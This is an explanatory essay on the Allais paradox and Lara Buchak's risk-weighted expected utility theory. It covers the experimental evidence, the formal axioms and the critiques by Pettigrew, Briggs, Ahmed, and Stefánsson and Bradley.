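# Buchak's Risk-Weighted Expected Utility and the Rationality of the Allais Preferences

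## The Allais choices and the answers on offer before 2013

The Allais paradox is a clash between expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, and the way many people choose among four gambles. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the gambles in 1952 and published them in 1953. According to the theory, a rational person takes the option whose outcomes are best on average, weighting each outcome by its probability. Nobody who follows that rule could make the choices Allais had in mind, whatever they want. So either the people who make them are mistaken, or the rule is too strict as a standard of rationality. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), the philosopher Lara Buchak argued that the rule is too strict and proposed a more permissive one, risk-weighted expected utility.

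### Four gambles and a hundred tickets

Imagine drawing one ticket at random from a hundred. Each gamble fixes a prize for every ticket:

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| B | nothing | $5M | $1M |
| C | nothing | $5M | nothing |
| D | $1M | $1M | nothing |

People make two choices. The first is between A, which is $1M for sure, and B, which offers an 89% chance of $1M, a 10% chance of $5M and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between C, a 10% chance of $5M, and D, an 11% chance of $1M. The Allais preferences are A over B and C over D.

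In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, a paper drawn largely from the book, Buchak gives the reasoning to a character called Maurice. When choosing between C and D, Maurice notes that he may well get nothing either way and that his chances of winning something are almost the same, so he picks the gamble with the bigger prize. Between A and B, he picks the guaranteed million because the chance of five million does not make up for the risk of getting nothing.

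Buchak attributes these preferences to most people, but most early experiments found violations of expected utility in less than half of their subjects. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, a history of the subject, reports rates between 27% and 61% in the experiments of 1968 to 1979, with most between 27% and 42%. The 61% came from Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who had artfully chosen the numbers in their gambles. Allais's own poll found 46%. The direction of the violations is more telling than their number, because people who depart from expected utility mostly choose A and C, and seldom B and D, which is hard to attribute to random slips.

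### Why no expected-utility maximizer can choose this way

Expected utility (EU) has two ingredients. A utility function u gives each outcome a number for how much the person values it, and a probability measures how likely she thinks the outcome is. For a gamble with outcomes x₁ to xₙ and probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and an EU maximizer prefers the gamble with the higher total. A utility scale has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit, as temperature scales do. For anyone who prefers a million dollars to nothing it is therefore harmless to set u($0) = 0 and u($1M) = 1. That leaves one unknown, u($5M) = k.

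- EU(C) = 0.10k and EU(D) = 0.11, so preferring C to D requires k > 1.1.
- EU(A) = 1 and EU(B) = 0.89 + 0.10k, so preferring A to B requires k < 1.1.

No value of k allows both Allais choices. Someone with k = 2 has to take B and C, while someone with k = 1.05, for whom the extra four million adds very little, has to take A and D.

Philosophers disagree about what utility is. Realists take it to measure how strongly a person wants something, which they think is independent of her preferences between gambles. Constructivists take it to be whatever quantity her preferences maximize on average. The proof works on either view, because it covers every possible k and assumes only that the person has the two preferences.

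The table shows the source of the conflict without using utilities. On tickets 12 to 100, A and B pay the same as each other, and so do C and D. Without that column, row A matches row D and row B matches row C. The American statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of rational choice on the sure-thing principle, under which a preference between two acts should not depend on states in which both give the same outcome. The column for tickets 12 to 100 is then irrelevant to both choices, so anyone who obeys the principle prefers A to B exactly when she prefers D to C.

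A closely related principle, the independence axiom, concerns gambles with stated probabilities. If a person prefers gamble p to gamble q, she must still prefer p when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third gamble r. In the Allais choices, let the side gamble pay $5M with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. B is then an 11% chance of the side gamble plus an 89% chance of $1M, and C is an 11% chance of the side gamble plus an 89% chance of nothing. A and D have the same structures as B and C respectively, with a sure $1M in place of the side gamble. By independence, both choices depend on whether the person prefers a sure $1M to the side gamble, so she must prefer A to B exactly when she prefers D to C.

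Early writers often treated the two principles as the same, but Mongin stresses that they are not mathematically equivalent. The sure-thing principle applies to choices described in terms of states of the world, such as which ticket is drawn, and Allais originally gave only probabilities. The argument from independence instead needs the extra premise that a two-stage gamble is equivalent to the one-stage gamble with the same final odds. A defender of the Allais preferences could in principle keep independence and reject that premise, though most decision theorists have taken independence to be the premise that the preferences violate.

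### Caution as a fact about money

EU theorists attribute risk aversion to diminishing marginal utility, which means that each further dollar is worth less to a person than the one before. Suppose someone prefers $50 to a fair coin flip between $0 and $100. If she maximizes EU, u($50) must exceed the average of u($0) and u($100), so the first $50 must add more utility than the second. In general, an EU maximizer who always prefers a sure sum to a gamble with the same average payout must have diminishing marginal utility.

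Buchak objects that two people could turn down the coin-flip for different reasons. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob gets as much out of the second $50 as out of the first, but he would rather be sure of something than risk ending up with nothing. He cares about a global property, a feature of the gamble as a whole such as its minimum or its spread. An EU theorist has to give Bob the same kind of utility curve as Alice.

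Explaining risk aversion by diminishing marginal utility alone has strange consequences at higher stakes, as the economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000. Take someone who, however rich she is, refuses a fair coin-flip between losing $100 and gaining $110. If diminishing marginal utility is the whole explanation, she must also refuse a coin-flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any sum, however large. Refusing the small bet means that a dollar at the top of the $210 range between loss and gain is worth at most 10/11 as much to her as a dollar at the bottom. Since she refuses at every wealth level, the same drop recurs every $210. A dollar is then worth less than 40% as much to her once she is $2,100 richer, and less than a ten-thousandth as much once she is $21,000 richer. Even an unlimited gain therefore adds only a limited amount of utility, which is too little to make up for the risk of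 losing $1,000.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, points out that Rabin's theorem needs more than a dislike of small bets. For it to apply to one person at one time, her present preferences must include refusing the bet at a long range of wealth levels that she does not have. Armendt might turn down the $100/$110 flip today, but he judges that he should take it if he had another $100,000, so the theorem does not apply to him. Rabin also has versions that need refusals only up to some ceiling, such as $350,000, but Armendt doubts that many people's current preferences meet even that condition. He concludes that EU is in less trouble than it first appears, though not that curved utility functions explain all caution. Allais's gambles are a clearer problem for EU, since they need only two preferences and no assumptions about other wealth levels.

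### Three responses

Briggs (2015), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, sorts the responses into three. A defender of EU can call the Allais preferences irrational, or can redescribe the outcomes so that the gambles no longer share the prizes the proof relies on, for instance by treating "nothing, after passing up a sure million" as worse than plain "nothing". The third response is to give up EU as the standard of rationality.

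Savage called the preferences irrational. He had reversed a preference of his own and wrote of the reversal, "I have corrected an error". Allais disagreed, but according to Mongin he too was arguing about rationality, since he meant the gambles as an argument about the "rational man" and not the "real man". Mongin distinguishes the weak conclusion that the Allais preferences are not irrational from the strong conclusion that some choices that fit EU are themselves irrational, at least for a very prudent person. Allais needed only the weak conclusion against Savage. Buchak also needs only the weak conclusion, since her theory counts EU maximizers as rational too.

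### Do people stand by their choices?

Savage's remark suggests a test. If the Allais preferences are errors, people should want to correct them once they see the argument.

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon tested business executives on choices of this kind. His subjects chose between the gambles, then read two prepared answers, one defending the choices that fit EU and the other defending the Allais preferences, and said which was more logical. Buchak (2017) reports the figures in *Replies to Commentators*. In one experiment, 40% of subjects made the Allais choices and 80% picked the Allais reasoning. In another, which described the options more qualitatively, about the same share made the Allais choices and 50% picked the reasoning. So some people found the Allais reasoning more logical even though they had not made the Allais choices. But MacCrimmon also interviewed his subjects, and a substantial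 portion of them switched to EU after talking with the experimenter. It is hard to tell whether the interviews cleared up a confusion or the experimenter simply talked them into a different answer.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky replaced the interview with a second round of choices. After reading the arguments, 17 of their 29 subjects made the Allais choices. Slovic and Tversky then had new subjects rate the arguments before choosing. Mongin reports that these ratings tended to favour Allais, while the choices clearly fitted EU. Slovic and Tversky could not reconcile the two results and drew no overall conclusion.

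The most careful evidence on Savage's side comes from Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*. They asked 110 people, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted various rules to make choices for them, with real money at stake. The subjects then chose between lotteries themselves, and the experimenters showed them any clash between a rule they had picked and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, or leave things as they were. Independence was a popular rule, which 83% selected, yet three quarters of those people went on to violate it. In the 96 clashes that resulted, subjects changed their lottery choices to fit the axiom 34% of the time and dropped the axiom 16% of the time. In 47% of cases they left the inconsistency standing. (The paper's headline figure, that people revised 47% of violations to fit the axiom, pools six different axioms.)

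People who settled the matter one way or the other favoured the axiom by two to one. But Nielsen and Rehbeck had also included deliberately silly rules as a check, among them the reverse of independence. In an online follow-up with 500 participants, people who had selected this reversed rule changed their choices to fit it 31% of the time, the same rate as for independence itself. Some of the revisions may therefore have been made because people defer to any rule they have already selected.

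Branch independence is the closest of the six axioms to the Allais case. It says that replacing a part shared by two gambles with another shared part should not change the preference between them. Such a replacement turns A and B into D and C. The laboratory results support Savage better on this axiom. When subjects' choices clashed with it, they revised the choices in 55% of cases and never simply dropped the axiom, though there were only 22 such clashes.

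In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) suspected that the silly rules had made the serious ones look good by comparison. They left out the silly rules, let everyone revisit their decisions whether or not they had been inconsistent, and presented all the choices bearing on an axiom together. Only 40% of their 237 subjects endorsed branch independence at the outset. Across the four axioms tested, about 70% of the clearly interpretable violations were intentional, meaning that the person kept the choices and declined the axiom. Intentional violations also outnumbered mistakes for branch independence alone. However, the team had picked lotteries in which a person might break an axiom to avoid later regret, which is a different motive from Maurice's concern for a guaranteed minimum.

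Across these studies, many people stand by choices that violate the relevant axioms after seeing the conflict, while many others revise them. Buchak counts the persistence as evidence for her view and contrasts it with intransitive preferences (preferring x to y, y to z and z to x), which people are more willing to give up. The contrast supports her view, but the evidence is too mixed to confirm or refute Savage's charge.

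### Changing the theory

By the 1980s economists had formal theories that could accommodate the Allais preferences. The simplest idea is to replace each probability with a weight, so that a 1% chance, say, may count for more or less than 1%. But if each outcome is weighted separately, a gamble can be rated worse than a sum it is certain to match or beat. Suppose the weight is the square of the probability, and a gamble has a hundred equally likely tickets, each paying a different sum from $1,000,000 to $1,000,099. Each ticket gets a weight of 0.0001, so all hundred together get 0.01, and the gamble is rated about a hundredth as good as a sure million, even though every ticket pays at least a million.

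Rank-dependent theories avoid this by weighting the chance of doing *at least* as well as a given outcome. Every ticket in the example pays at least a million, so the first million counts in full. An outcome's weight therefore depends on both its probability and its rank among the gamble's outcomes from worst to best. Such a theory allows the Allais preferences, because raising the chance of at least a million from 99% to 100% can matter more than raising the chance of winning something from 10% to 11%.

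John Quiggin published a theory of this kind, anticipated utility, in 1982. David Schmeidler and Itzhak Gilboa developed another, Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler set out in a 1989 paper. Buchak acknowledges that her formula belongs to the same family, but she objects that neither theory separates a person's beliefs from their attitude to risk. Quiggin took the probabilities as given from outside. Schmeidler attached weights directly to events, for cases where people may have no exact probabilities in mind. A low weight on a good event might therefore reflect doubt that it will happen or reluctance to rely on it.

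A larger gap is that these theories do not show whether the choices are rational. Economists wanted them mainly to predict what people do, and a formula can fit a mistake as well as it fits a sensible policy. A good model of intransitive choice, for example, would not make intransitivity rational. People can also make the same choices for different reasons. Buchak cites a 2003 study in which Adam Oliver put health versions of the gambles to 38 people. Fourteen showed the Allais pattern, and seven of those gave reasons for both choices. Two of the seven gave reasons that suggest rank-dependent weighting. Another two seemed to be judging outcomes as gains or losses against a shifting starting point, which Buchak regards as irrational, and three mixed the two. A rank-dependent formula could describe the choices of all seven, so its fit to their behaviour does not show which of them were reasonable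 and which were confused. To separate them, one needs an argument that giving extra weight to the worse outcomes is a sensible way to pursue one's ends.

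## Buchak's 2013 theory and her argument that the Allais choices are rational

Buchak's departure from expected utility is easiest to see in a gamble with two outcomes. If p is the probability of the better outcome, then

EU = u(low) + p[u(high) − u(low)].

This is the usual average in a different arrangement. It starts from the worse outcome, which the person will get at least, and adds the possible improvement multiplied by its probability. Buchak agrees that a bigger or likelier improvement should add more. She denies that it must count in exact proportion to its probability, so her rule puts r(p) in place of p:

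REU = u(low) + r(p)[u(high) − u(low)].

Here r is the person's risk function. It turns each probability into a weight between 0 and 1 and never decreases as the probability rises, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. Her running example is r(p) = p². Someone with this function might also have linear utility for money, so each dollar adds the same amount of utility. A coin flip for $0 or $100 is then worth $25 to him, because the 1/2 chance of $100 gets a weight of only 1/4.

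Ahmed (2016), in a review of *Risk and Rationality*, calculates how the same person would value a coin flip to win or lose $1. The person would pay up to 50 cents to avoid it. Reducing the loss by 67 cents or raising the prize by $2 would make the bet acceptable. A dollar on the losing side therefore counts three times as much as a dollar on the winning side, although heads and tails are equally likely and he values every dollar the same.

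### Gambles with more outcomes

With more than two outcomes, the rule climbs from the worst to the best and weights each step up by r of the probability of getting at least that far. Write the outcomes in order as x₁ to xₙ, and let Pᵢ be the probability of doing at least as well as xᵢ. Then

REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + … + r(Pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)].

Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, describes a man choosing between a dull, stable job with utility 4 and a job at a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of spectacular success (7). He is sure of 1, has an 80% chance of 3 more, a 30% chance of another 2 and a 1% chance of a final 1. Three people could agree on all these numbers and still value the start-up differently:

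- With r(p) = p, it is worth 1 + 0.8×3 + 0.3×2 + 0.01×1 = 4.01, so it narrowly beats the stable job.
- With r(p) = p², it is worth 1 + 0.64×3 + 0.09×2 + 0.0001×1 = 3.10, and the stable job wins easily.
- With r(p) = √p, it is worth about 4.88.

Richard Pettigrew's *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) represents the calculation as a stack of horizontal rectangles. Each rectangle's height is a step up in utility, and its width is the probability of reaching at least that level. The risk function r shrinks or stretches the widths of the rectangles above the bottom one, whose width stays the same because r(1) = 1.

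The first person in the list is an EU maximizer. The second has a convex risk function, one that gets steeper as p rises, and Buchak calls such people risk-avoidant. At the extreme, r is 0 for every probability below 1, and the person considers only the worst outcome. A person at the opposite extreme considers only the best outcome.

Because r never decreases, making a good outcome more probable never makes a gamble worse, so preferences respect weak stochastic dominance. If r is strictly increasing, making a good outcome more probable always makes the gamble better, so preferences also respect strict stochastic dominance. A person who looks only at the worst outcome satisfies the weak version but not the strict one, since a free coin flip for $100 is worth nothing to him. Buchak's axioms exclude him because they require people to prefer an act that is never worse than another and has some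 chance of being better.

### The Allais calculation

Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*, set out the model Buchak uses for the Allais gambles in her book. It has the risk function r(p) = p² and utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1M and 2 for $5M.

- REU(A) = 1
- REU(B) = 0.99²×1 + 0.10²×1 = 0.9901
- REU(C) = 0.10²×2 = 0.02
- REU(D) = 0.11²×1 = 0.0121

So A beats B and C beats D. The step from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to the weight, while the step from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Under expected utility, both steps add 0.01.

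The utility of $5M, again called k, need not be exactly 2. C beats D when 0.01k > 0.0121, so k must exceed 1.21. A beats B when 1 > 0.9801 + 0.01(k − 1), so k must be below 2.99. Someone with this risk function and a k of 3 would take B and C, as an EU maximizer with the same utilities would. A convex risk function therefore doesn't guarantee the Allais preferences.

For other risk functions, the two conditions become k > r(0.11)/r(0.10) and k < 1 + [1 − r(0.99)]/r(0.10). Some value of k satisfies both exactly when

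r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99).

Buchak writes that the Allais preferences maximize REU only if r is convex, but this inequality, which she gives in a footnote, is weaker than convexity because it compares the slope of r in only two places. Consider the function r(p) = 4p³ − 6p² + 3p, which is steep at both ends and flat in the middle. Someone with this function treats a 10% chance as if it were about 24%, which is not cautious. Yet the left side of the inequality is 0.019 and the right side is 0.029, so this person can have the Allais preferences, provided k lies between about 1.08 and 1.12. The Allais choices therefore show that a person cares more about the last step to certainty than about a small step far from it, but not that the person is risk-avoidant in general.

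### The case for a third judgment

Buchak's argument that people who make the Allais choices may be reasoning well starts with Alice and Bob, who both turn down the coin flip for $0 or $100. REU can represent Alice, who needs only her bus fare, with a utility curve that flattens after $50 and the risk function r(p) = p, and Bob with linear utility and a convex risk function. Giving each of them $50 first would reveal the difference, because Alice would then hardly care whether she got another $50 or the coin flip, while Bob would still want the sure $50.

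Bob's kind of caution also does not have the consequence that Rabin derived from diminishing marginal utility. Suppose a person has linear utility, r(0.5) = 0.47 and no uncertainty about her other wealth. She refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110 at any level of wealth. But she accepts a coin flip between losing $1,000 and gaining any amount above about $1,128, whereas Rabin's EU maximizer must refuse to risk the $1,000 however large the gain.

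According to Buchak, a person choosing a means to her ends must judge how much she values each end and how likely each act is to bring it about. She must also decide how far to trade a secure minimum against the chance of more, because the first two judgments don't settle whether to choose an act that guarantees something fairly good or one that offers a chance of something much better. EU theory requires everyone to make this trade-off in the same way, by going by the average and ignoring the spread.

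Buchak then claims that rationality doesn't dictate this third judgment, just as it doesn't dictate what to desire. Two people may both want as much money as they can get, but one thinks a high chance of a moderate sum serves that aim better, while the other prefers a small chance of a fortune. Their shared aim doesn't determine which of them is right, because it doesn't rank gambles without a further rule for comparing them.

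An EU theorist can accept that people need such a rule and still deny that they may choose their own. Rational people can start from different opinions, for instance, but they must all obey the laws of probability. Buchak and the EU theorist disagree about whether the third judgment is like a taste, which can vary freely between rational people, or like a law of reasoning. Buchak's example of the two people who want money makes it plausible that the judgment is like a taste, but it can't settle the question, because a good independent argument for averaging would show that one of them is making a mistake.

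Buchak accepts that there may be such arguments and concludes that the burden is on EU's defenders to supply one. This is reasonable, since she needs to show only that the Allais preferences are not irrational. Much of the book is about the arguments they have offered, including the charge that REU maximizers end up worse off over a series of choices.

Briggs worries that REU "might rationalize too much" and suggests a compromise in which EU and REU are standards for different levels of idealization. Maurice could then meet one standard of rationality but not a more demanding one. Buchak wants more, since she offers REU as a rival account of ideal rationality.

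### Which tradeoffs have to be consistent

The argument so far assumes that Bob's utility for money is linear. A constructivist, for whom utility is whatever a person's preferences reveal, will ask how we could infer this from his choices. Buchak answers by proving a representation theorem, which states that if a person's preferences obey seven axioms, that person maximizes REU for exactly one probability function, exactly one risk function and a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and unit.

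Several of the axioms, such as transitivity, also appear in the matching theorem for EU. The main dispute is about tradeoffs between states. Buchak illustrates this dispute with four pairs of gambles on a coin. The last column gives each gamble's value to someone with linear utility and r(0.5) = 1/3, who therefore gives the worse side of the coin two thirds of the weight.

| First gamble | Second gamble | Values |
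|---|---|---|
| Heads $10, tails $150 | Heads $0, tails $170 | $56.67 and $56.67 |
| Heads $110, tails $150 | Heads $100, tails $170 | $123.33 and $123.33 |
| Heads $10, tails $50 | Heads $0, tails $70 | $23.33 and $23.33 |
| Heads $110, tails $50 | Heads $100, tails $70 | $70 and $80 |

In the first row, improving the heads prize from $0 to $10 makes up for losing $20 on tails. In the second row, improving it from $100 to $110 does the same. An EU theorist infers that the two improvements add equal utility, so each can make up for any loss the other can. In the third row, the improvement from $0 to $10 also makes up for a drop from $70 to $50 on tails. The improvement from $100 to $110 must then make up for that drop too, which rules out the preference in the fourth row. Buchak calls this requirement Unrestricted Tradeoff Consistency.

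Her own axiom, Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency, requires such agreement only among comonotonic acts, which never rank two states in opposite orders. Tails is the better side in the first three rows, but heads is better in the fourth, so there the extra $10 goes to the best outcome and the $20 comes out of the worst. Buchak compares this with taking money from some people to give to others. One might accept taking $20 from the richest person to give $10 to the poorest, but reject the reverse.

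The Allais gambles have the same feature. Ticket 1 pays less than tickets 12 to 100 in gamble B but more than them in gamble D. B and D are therefore not comonotonic, so the restricted axiom doesn't tie the choice between A and B to the choice between C and D.

Another of Buchak's axioms, Strong Comparative Probability, is meant to rule out the possibility that the person in the table is simply a pessimist, who thinks heads more likely whenever heads would be bad for him. Suppose a person would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another. The axiom requires the same preference for every other pair of prizes, whatever the rest of the gamble pays. His bets then reveal a single ranking of events by likelihood, which the theorem turns into a stable probability function p, and r measures how much the worse outcomes matter to him. Choices alone might not reveal that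 someone believed luck turned against every gamble he held, in exactly the proportions given by r. But he would have no settled opinion about the coin itself, so p is the better candidate for a person's beliefs.

Briggs notes that the theorem inherits several weaknesses from Savage's framework. For example, it assumes preferences over an implausibly large range of acts and can only represent beliefs that match a person's betting odds. Savage-style EU theorems have them too, so these weaknesses don't favour either side.

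Ahmed objects to the axioms themselves. REU respects dominance over individual states but can violate it over events, which are groups of states. In the book's Allais model, suppose the person learned that the ticket was one of the first eleven. B would then give her a 10/11 chance of $5M, worth (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, against 1 for A. On the other 89 tickets A and B pay the same. B is therefore better on one group of tickets and equally good on the other, yet she prefers A when she doesn't know which group the ticket is in.

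Buchak replies that dominance has force only when the gambles are described as finely as possible, and at that level neither dominates the other, because A does better on ticket 1 and B on tickets 2 to 11. Ahmed answers with a simpler case. Suppose you prefer lottery ticket X to ticket Y, and a coin flip will give you one of them on heads and a fixed prize on tails. It seems obvious that you should want X on heads, but REU allows you to choose Y. A defender can say that the prize on tails changes which outcomes of X are the worst of the whole gamble, and that a cautious person cares about exactly this. As Ahmed says of a similar reply, this identifies the disagreement more than it resolves it. His example shows the counterintuitive implications of Buchak's position more clearly than the Allais gambles do, because few people start with an intuition in favour of choosing Y.

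### Is a risk attitude a kind of desire?

Buchak says that r measures how a person "structures the realization of his aims". Philosophers often distinguish beliefs, which people try to fit to the world, from desires, which people try to satisfy by changing the world. Buchak says that r is neither a belief about how things will turn out nor a desire for more or less risk.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2016), in *What is Risk Aversion?*, think that risk attitudes pass Buchak's own test for desires. Bob prefers a world in which he has a sure sum to one in which he has a gamble with the same average payout, and he acts on that preference by turning down bets and hedging the risks he already has.

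This objection may apply equally to an EU maximizer, who tries to hold gambles with high averages. Yet nobody concludes that she has an additional desire for high averages. She wants money, and averaging is her way of pursuing it. Buchak can likewise say that Bob wants money and that securing a decent minimum is his way of pursuing it.

Stefánsson and Bradley also offer a theory in which people have desires about chances as well as about goods. Bob may value every dollar equally and yet value a half chance of $100 less than he values $50. He then refuses the coin flip, and the theory explains this without a separate risk function. The theory also counts the Allais choices as rational, but for a different reason, which is that people can rationally desire what they like. Buchak (2022) points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* that such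 a person still maximizes expected desirability. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, the Allais preferences give no reason to abandon averaging, so long as the average covers desires about chances.

Stefánsson and Bradley's theory has to allow a person to care about the chance of a prize even after she knows whether she has won it. They defend this as a permissible value. Buchak's Bob doesn't need to care about this, and can be indifferent to how risky it was to get the $100 once he has it. REU also gives each person one risk function for everything, while Stefánsson and Bradley can easily describe a professional gambler who is relaxed about money in the casino but extremely careful with his health.

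Stefánsson and Bradley claim a further advantage in a case with two coins. One coin is known to be fair, and the other is known to have either two heads or two tails, with no clue as to which. Many people would pay more for a bet on heads with the fair coin, although they think heads equally likely on both. REU values the bets equally because each has a one-half chance of winning. Stefánsson and Bradley can explain the preference if each further increase in the chance of winning is worth less than the one before, because a known one-half chance is then better than an equal probability of having no chance or being certain to win.

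But this explanation doesn't work for Bob. He values each dollar equally and refuses the coin flip for $100, so a half chance of $100 must be worth less to him than half the value of $100. A bet on the strange coin is equally likely to give him no chance of $100 or certainty of it. If being certain of $100 is as good as having it, that bet is worth half the value of $100. Their theory therefore implies that Bob should prefer the strange coin to the fair one. They can describe someone who is cautious about both risks and unknown chances, but only by giving them diminishing marginal utility for money, which Bob doesn't have.

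## Pettigrew and Briggs defend expected utility in 2015, and Buchak replies

Like Stefánsson and Bradley, Pettigrew wants to keep both the Allais preferences and averaging. In *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015), he accepts the preferences that REU permits but argues that EU can account for all of them. R. A. Briggs, by contrast, argues in *Costs of Abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle* (2015) that these preferences lead to bad decisions over time. Buchak answered both in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, borrowing Briggs's characters Eulalie, who maximizes EU, and Rhoda, who maximizes REU with r(p) = p².

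### Estimating the value of an act

Pettigrew first set out his argument for averaging in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014). He points out that a representation theorem can't show which rule a person ought to use, because it assumes a rule from the start. Another rule might square each probability and each utility before multiplying them and adding the products. Anyone who obeys Savage's axioms maximizes that total too, provided we rescale the inputs. For instance, we could record a probability of 1/4 as 1/2, so that squaring it gives 1/4. The theorem gives no reason to prefer either rule, so averaging needs a separate argument.

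Pettigrew takes the argument from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. One premise is that a person should prefer one act to another exactly when she estimates its utility to be higher. If all I want is wine, and I estimate that the left-hand bottle holds more, it seems irrational to choose the right-hand one. The other premise is that her estimate of any quantity should be its expected value, the average weighted by her probabilities. Together, the premises imply that she should maximize EU.

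The second premise rests on a theorem of de Finetti's. Estimates are better the closer they are to the truth, and a credence, or degree of belief, is an estimate of a number that is 1 if a claim is true and 0 if it is false. De Finetti measured the error of a set of estimates by squaring the difference between each estimate and the true value, then adding the squares. He proved that if a person's estimates and credences don't fit together as expectations, some other set that does is closer to the truth in every possible state. If they do fit together, no other set is closer in every state.

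Buchak illustrates the theorem with a fair coin and three acts, with payoffs in utils, or units of utility:

| Act | Value if heads | Value if tails | Eulalie's figure | Rhoda's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | 100 | 0 | 50 | 25 |
| Bet on tails | 0 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
| Don't bet | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Whichever way the coin lands, Rhoda's figures for the two bets are off by 75 and 25, while Eulalie's are both off by 50. The squared errors add up to 6,250 for Rhoda and 5,000 for Eulalie. Both women also have credences of one half in heads and in tails, which add 0.5 to each total. Rhoda's total error is therefore 6,250.5 and Eulalie's is 5,000.5.

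We can see why by treating each set of figures as a point in space. One point represents the true values if the coin lands heads, and another represents the true values if it lands tails. The sets of expectations are the points on the straight line between those two. Rhoda's point is off the line, so moving it to the nearest point on the line, which in this example is Eulalie's, brings it closer to both ends.

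The result depends on how we measure distance. If we add up the misses without squaring them, Rhoda's 75 and 25 give the same total as Eulalie's 50 and 50. Pettigrew can reply that his argument works for a broad family of measures, the Bregman divergences, and that unsquared distance has faults. For example, someone who is 60% confident of rain would minimize her expected unsquared error by becoming certain of rain.

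Buchak also points out that the theorem's better set of figures may not preserve the person's beliefs. Suppose the bet on heads is the only act under consideration. Rhoda's figure of 25 is then closer to the truth than Eulalie's if the coin lands tails, so Eulalie's figures no longer beat Rhoda's in both states. Some set of expectations still does, but the nearest one values the bet at about 25 and puts the probability of heads at about 25%. To be more accurate in every state by this measure, Rhoda would have to stop believing that the coin is fair.

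Buchak's main reply is that Rhoda's 25 rates the bet as a means to her ends, compared with the other acts on offer. It is not an estimate of what the bet will turn out to be worth, which is either 0 or 100. Rhoda also minds some errors more than others, since she gives more weight to getting the bad outcomes right. Pettigrew therefore assumes part of what he set out to prove when he uses a measure that treats all errors alike. Rhoda's choice to decline the bet is not self-defeating, because no other act does better in both states.

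This reply casts doubt on the wine example. If the left-hand bottle is either full or empty and the right-hand one is certainly 40% full, the expected amount on the left may be higher, but it isn't obvious that someone who wants only wine must choose it. Whether she must is the original dispute about averaging. Buchak concedes that if REU is right, we can't see someone choosing between acts as trying to estimate the acts' values accurately, at least in the ordinary sense of accuracy.

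Later work supports Buchak's claim that squared error doesn't suit Rhoda, but it also adds to the problems for her theory. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2020), in *Accurate Updating for the Risk-Sensitive*, explain that if people like Rhoda judged their own credences by squared error, they would usually rate other credences as more accurate. If Rhoda were 80% confident of rain, she would favour a credence of 64%, and once there she would favour 50%, without any new evidence. Other measures avoid this for a single claim. One that works for r(p) = p² divides the squared error by the credence or by one minus the credence, whichever is larger. It is unclear whether an attractive measure exists for a whole set of credences. And if the right measure of accuracy depends on a person's risk function, her attitude to risk is not as separate from what she values as Buchak's theory suggests.

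### Redescribing the outcomes

Pettigrew still has to show that averaging permits the Allais preferences. He does so by describing each outcome in more detail, so that winning $1M from a sure thing and winning $1M from a gamble count as different outcomes and can have different utilities.

Buchak had argued in her book that this strategy faces a dilemma. If an EU theorist can describe outcomes as finely as she likes and give them any utilities, she can attribute almost any utilities and any probabilities at all to the same person. We then learn very little from EU about what the person believes or wants. But Buchak thought that if the theorist limits the descriptions or the utilities enough to prevent this, no consistent set of utilities will reproduce the preferences.

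One natural way of redefining utilities leads to the inconsistency. REU gives each outcome in a gamble a weight that depends on its rank. We get an outcome's new utility by dividing this weight by the outcome's probability and multiplying the result by its original utility. The ordinary average of the new utilities then equals the gamble's REU. But when two outcomes have the same original utility, their new utilities depend on which we list first, and nothing in the gamble determines that order. Suppose a gamble has utilities 3, 5, 5 and 6 with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.4. If we list the 0.2 outcome before the 0.1 outcome, the 0.2 outcome's new utility is 6 and the 0.1 outcome's is 4.5. If we list them the other way round, the 0.2 outcome's new utility is 5 and the 0.1 outcome's is 6.5.

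Pettigrew's solution is to lump tied outcomes together before calculating their weight. Both fives then become 5.5, whatever the order. Buchak calls the solution ingenious and accepts that it answers her objection. But she finds a different problem, which also appears in a gamble without ties:

| | Worst outcome | Middle outcome | Best outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
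| Original utility | 3 | 5 | 6 |
| New utility | 5.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Original utility minus 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| New utility after subtracting 3 | 0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

The new utilities in the third row average 4.14, which is the gamble's REU for Rhoda, as it should be. Yet the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Buchak is willing to accept this, because a redescribed outcome includes its probability and its place in the gamble, so its utility may not reflect what Rhoda would choose for certain. She is more worried about the last row. Subtracting 3 from every original utility only moves the arbitrary zero and doesn't change Rhoda's preferences, but it moves the new utility of the worst outcome from above that of the best to below it. If there is a fact about how Rhoda ranks the redescribed outcomes, these numbers can't represent it.

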